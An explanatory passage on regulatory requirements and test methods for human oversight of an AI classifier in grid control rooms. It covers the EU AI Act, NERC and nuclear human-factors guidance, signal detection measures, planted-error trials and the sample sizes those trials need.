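The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, which is the company that uses the system. A grid company that builds its own classifier has both sets.

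Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
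- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. A record of how recent alarms turned out would help with the first and third items, and an "off" control that the operator is allowed to use would cover the last.

The second item is weaker than it looks because it only requires the provider to enable people to "remain aware" of a tendency, which a provider might try to do with a warning on the screen. In Skitka's flight simulations, adding the word "Verify" to every message made no difference. The article requires a second person to confirm a result separately only for some biometric identification systems, not for an "attack" label.

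The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The company must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. For a grid classifier, that could mean checking whether a new network layout or a missing sensor has made the live data unlike the data the developers used.

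The provider designs the screen, but the deployer decides how many people are on shift and what else they have to do. A screen that works well for an operator with one task may fail for one who also answers telephone calls. Neither company can discover this without testing the screen with the staffing and duties operators will have on shift.

The EU AI Act gives purposes for the logs but prescribes no format or specific fields, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026). A log could therefore record every label the classifier produced but not whether the operator accepted it. A company that wants to study its oversight should record both, with the times.

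### December 2027, with exceptions

These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. One reason it gave was that technical standards were late.

A classifier already in service on 2 December 2027 will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provision does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether retraining counts, and a model may need retraining whenever the network changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

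Providers and deployers of classifiers at every risk level must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", considering each person's training and the setting in which they use the system. Since the July amendment, the European Union has stated that providers and deployers do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Companies still lack the standards they would need to check whether their human oversight is "effective". Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, which Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies as a quality management standard. The draft on logging and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was unfinished in April 2026. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14,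 but it cannot give a company the legal presumption of compliance that a published European standard provides.

### Grid and nuclear rules in North America

NERC's mandatory standards cover a company's tasks and tools, whatever technology those tools contain. Several address problems that contributed to the 2003 blackout. TOP-010-1(i) requires transmission operators to have a monitor that alerts the people on shift when the alarm processor fails. TOP-001 requires companies to give those people the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring and analysis tools. PER-005-2 requires systematic training, which for many companies must include emergency exercises on a simulator.

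These rules may not cover a classifier that runs in a separate window. Its failure might not count as a failure of the alarm processor, even if operators have come to depend on it. If the classifier feeds the main alarm list instead, the company has a strong reason to include it in the alarm monitoring.

The US nuclear industry has a more developed way of testing control rooms. Federal regulations require certain applicants to provide a control room design that reflects current human-factors principles. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use a guide, NUREG-0711, to review the applicant's work, from analysing the operators' tasks to designing the screens and training the crews. The process includes tests in which crews handle realistic events in a simulator and the applicant compares their performance with criteria set beforehand. A companion guide, NUREG-0700, covers displays and alarms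 in detail. In 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI, which discusses human factors but sets no new requirements.

| Document | Status | Bearing on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for high-risk grid systems | People must be able to oversee the system effectively |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Companies must support staff's AI literacy |
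| Commission's electricity examples | Draft guidance | Help decide which systems are high-risk |
| prEN 18229-1 | Unfinished standard | Would cover logging and human oversight |
| NERC's TOP and PER standards | Binding in the United States | Alarm monitoring, authority and training |
| NERC's situational-awareness guideline and AI white paper | Voluntary | Advice on operators' work and on AI |
| NUREG-0711 and NUREG-0700 | Guidance for nuclear reviewers | Human-factors process, simulator tests and displays |

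Of these documents, NUREG-0711 comes closest to a test of whether people can do their job with the equipment they have. Grid companies don't have to use it, but its approach would transfer well to their control rooms.

### Does requiring an overseer make things worse?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then give false assurance, leading an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame.

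Much of the evidence on automation bias supports the first step of Green's argument. The problem described in the second step could also arise on the grid. A company might accept a classifier with a high error rate because "the operator makes the final decision", even though the operator has two minutes and no independent reading. However, Green was writing about government agencies, where officials often have little more than the algorithm's score to go on. Grid operators usually have other instruments and can sometimes check whether a label is consistent with the physics.

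Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the decision.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. In a control room, the operator must therefore have the authority to reject a label and a way to see evidence against it. Operators' control over their own actions depends partly on having enough time and not being exhausted.

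These conditions make it easier to spot required oversight that operators can't carry out in practice. For example, if the only evidence against a label comes from a security investigation that takes weeks, training won't enable the operator to reject the label during the shift. But a company could meet every condition and its operators could still accept wrong labels, as the students in Berlin did after opening every reading they needed.

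Both replies therefore call for measurement, but the existing frameworks largely leave out how to do it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and that compliance tests will be complex. Leyli-abadi and colleagues think the Act and a related European checklist need to be made more specific to critical systems. Picault and Goubet plan to test their assistant's tools, then the AI that uses them, and then collect users' views on its usefulness and control, but those views would not show how often users accept a wrong result.

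### The overseer as a detector

One way to measure oversight is to treat the operator as a detector of the classifier's errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker proposed this approach in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). It draws on signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure separately how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they give one answer.

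| | Operator rejects the label | Operator accepts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Label is right | False rejection | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate alone is not enough, because an operator who rejected every label would catch every error and make the classifier useless. Sensitivity combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

As before, z is a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means the operator rejects right and wrong labels at the same rate. An operator who rejects 80% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones has a d′ of about 1.7.

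The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues shows what this adds. The table gives the experiment's results, recalculated as rejections. The d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages.

| What people saw | Rejected wrong predictions | Rejected correct predictions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 26% | 18% | 0.27 |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 46% | 41% | 0.13 |
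| Evidence for and against all three prices | 47% | 24% | 0.63 |

Hiding the prediction raised the hit rate by 20 percentage points, but people also disagreed with far more correct predictions, so they were no better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Evidence on all three prices produced about the same hit rate and also improved sensitivity, although only to 0.63, which is still poor.

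A grid company should calculate the rates separately for missed disturbances and wrong labels. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, training helped with missed faults but not with wrong diagnoses, and a single score would not have shown the difference.

### The person, the classifier and both together

Sensitivity does not reveal whether the operator makes the final result better. For that, the company has to compare the operator working without the classifier, the classifier with its labels accepted automatically, and the two together. Skitka's experiment with 100 events allows this comparison:

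| Who handled the events | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 83.7 |
| Monitor alone, with every instruction carried out | 88 |
| Students with the monitor | 88.7 |

The third row has the best result, by a small margin. The students dealt correctly with between five and six of the monitor's 12 failures, but they mishandled about five of the 88 events for which its instructions were right. Their oversight therefore produced a net gain of less than one correct event in a hundred.

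That small gain might still be worthwhile if the errors they corrected were the dangerous ones. The company should decide in advance how much weight to give each type of mistake, for instance by counting an attack mistaken for a fault as ten times as serious as the reverse. Otherwise it could choose weights that favor the arrangement it prefers.

The operator working alone needs the same ordinary alarms and displays as in the other tests. Each operator should see different events with and without the classifier, in a varied order, so that practice and memory do not affect the comparison as they did in PNNL's trial.

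### What to plant, and when to start the clock

Planted errors should resemble the ones the classifier makes. Developers can take them from held-out recordings, such as a short circuit the classifier missed, a lightning strike it labelled "attack", or a false alarm from a failing sensor. The simulator has to show everything else that operators would have seen at the time, including any reading that contradicts the label. Errors that nobody could have detected should be counted separately, because missing them reflects the limits of the equipment rather than the operator's attention.

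The clock should start when evidence contradicting the label first becomes available, and stop when the operator does something that shows they doubt the label, such as asking a field crew to confirm it. Opening the right window should not stop the clock, because people can look at a reading without taking it in.

The share of planted errors that operators catch in time is a fairer measure than average detection time, which can mislead because it leaves out the errors they never notice. Suppose operators catch six of ten planted errors after two minutes each and never notice the other four. The average detection time is two minutes. If operators would have 15 minutes to bring the grid back within its limits, a fairer result is "six of ten within 15 minutes". An error caught after 20 minutes would count as a miss.

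When operators miss an error in an exercise, the trainer could pause it and give them unlimited time with the same screen to help identify which condition for oversight was missing. If they now find the error, they probably lacked time or attention. If they still accept the label, they may lack the necessary evidence or training. If they doubted the label all along but followed a written procedure, the problem is how much authority the company gives them to act on their doubts.

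### Thirty errors without a miss

Suppose operators catch all 30 errors in a test. The result sounds conclusive, but it is compatible with a fairly high miss rate. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials, p is 9.5%, so operators who miss that share of errors would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of p.

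| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15%. Comparing two screens takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 20%, a company would need roughly 80 planted errors with each screen.

To keep errors rare, the test also needs many correct labels. If one label in 20 is wrong, a test with 30 errors needs 600 labelled events. Thirty operators could each handle 20 events, which would take each of them a little over three hours at ten minutes an event. Some sessions should contain no errors and others two, so that operators don't learn to expect exactly one.

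Testing three operators on ten errors each would be cheaper than testing thirty operators, but the results would be much less reliable. Suppose one operator in ten accepts every label and the rest catch every error, so the overall miss rate is 10%. A random sample of three would include no careless operators 73% of the time, and the test would then show a perfect score. With thirty operators, that would happen only 4% of the time.

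Few control rooms have thirty operators. Companies that use the same classifier and screen could pool their results, or one company could add a few trials to each year's training. If neither is possible, a company should report the upper limit its results support, for example that it found no misses in ten, so the miss rate could be as high as 26%. Even this modest finding is more informative than a certificate stating that a human is in the loop.

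### Why people watch more closely in a test

Even a large test will probably overstate how well operators oversee the classifier on an ordinary shift. During a test, operators know they are being watched, and they expect things to go wrong in a simulator. Planted errors are also usually more common than real ones. In an image-search experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

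The first planted error can change how people respond to the rest. In the second Berlin experiment, students who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to accept its next wrong diagnosis. If an operator faces ten planted errors in a morning, only their response to the first shows how they behave without a fresh reason for suspicion. The company should therefore report responses to first errors separately.

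Trainers can reduce the problem by hiding the errors late in ordinary training sessions, amid routine calls and alarms. They should tell operators beforehand that some exercises will include software faults, without giving the time or type, and explain the answers afterwards. The results should not count towards performance reviews, because an operator who fears punishment for accepting a wrong label has a reason to reject every doubtful one. That would raise the hit rate even if the operator were no better at telling wrong labels from right ones.

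Airports insert fictional weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine at work. Doing the same at a live transmission desk would be dangerous, because an operator might disconnect a line in response to an event that never happened.

A safer check is to compare behaviour in the simulator with the logs from real shifts. If operators open the relay record for 95% of "fault" labels in the test but only 60% on shift, the test has probably underestimated how many errors they miss. Engineers can also check what operators did when they saw labels that later proved wrong. Some of those errors will be found only after a long investigation, so the company may need to keep its logs longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.
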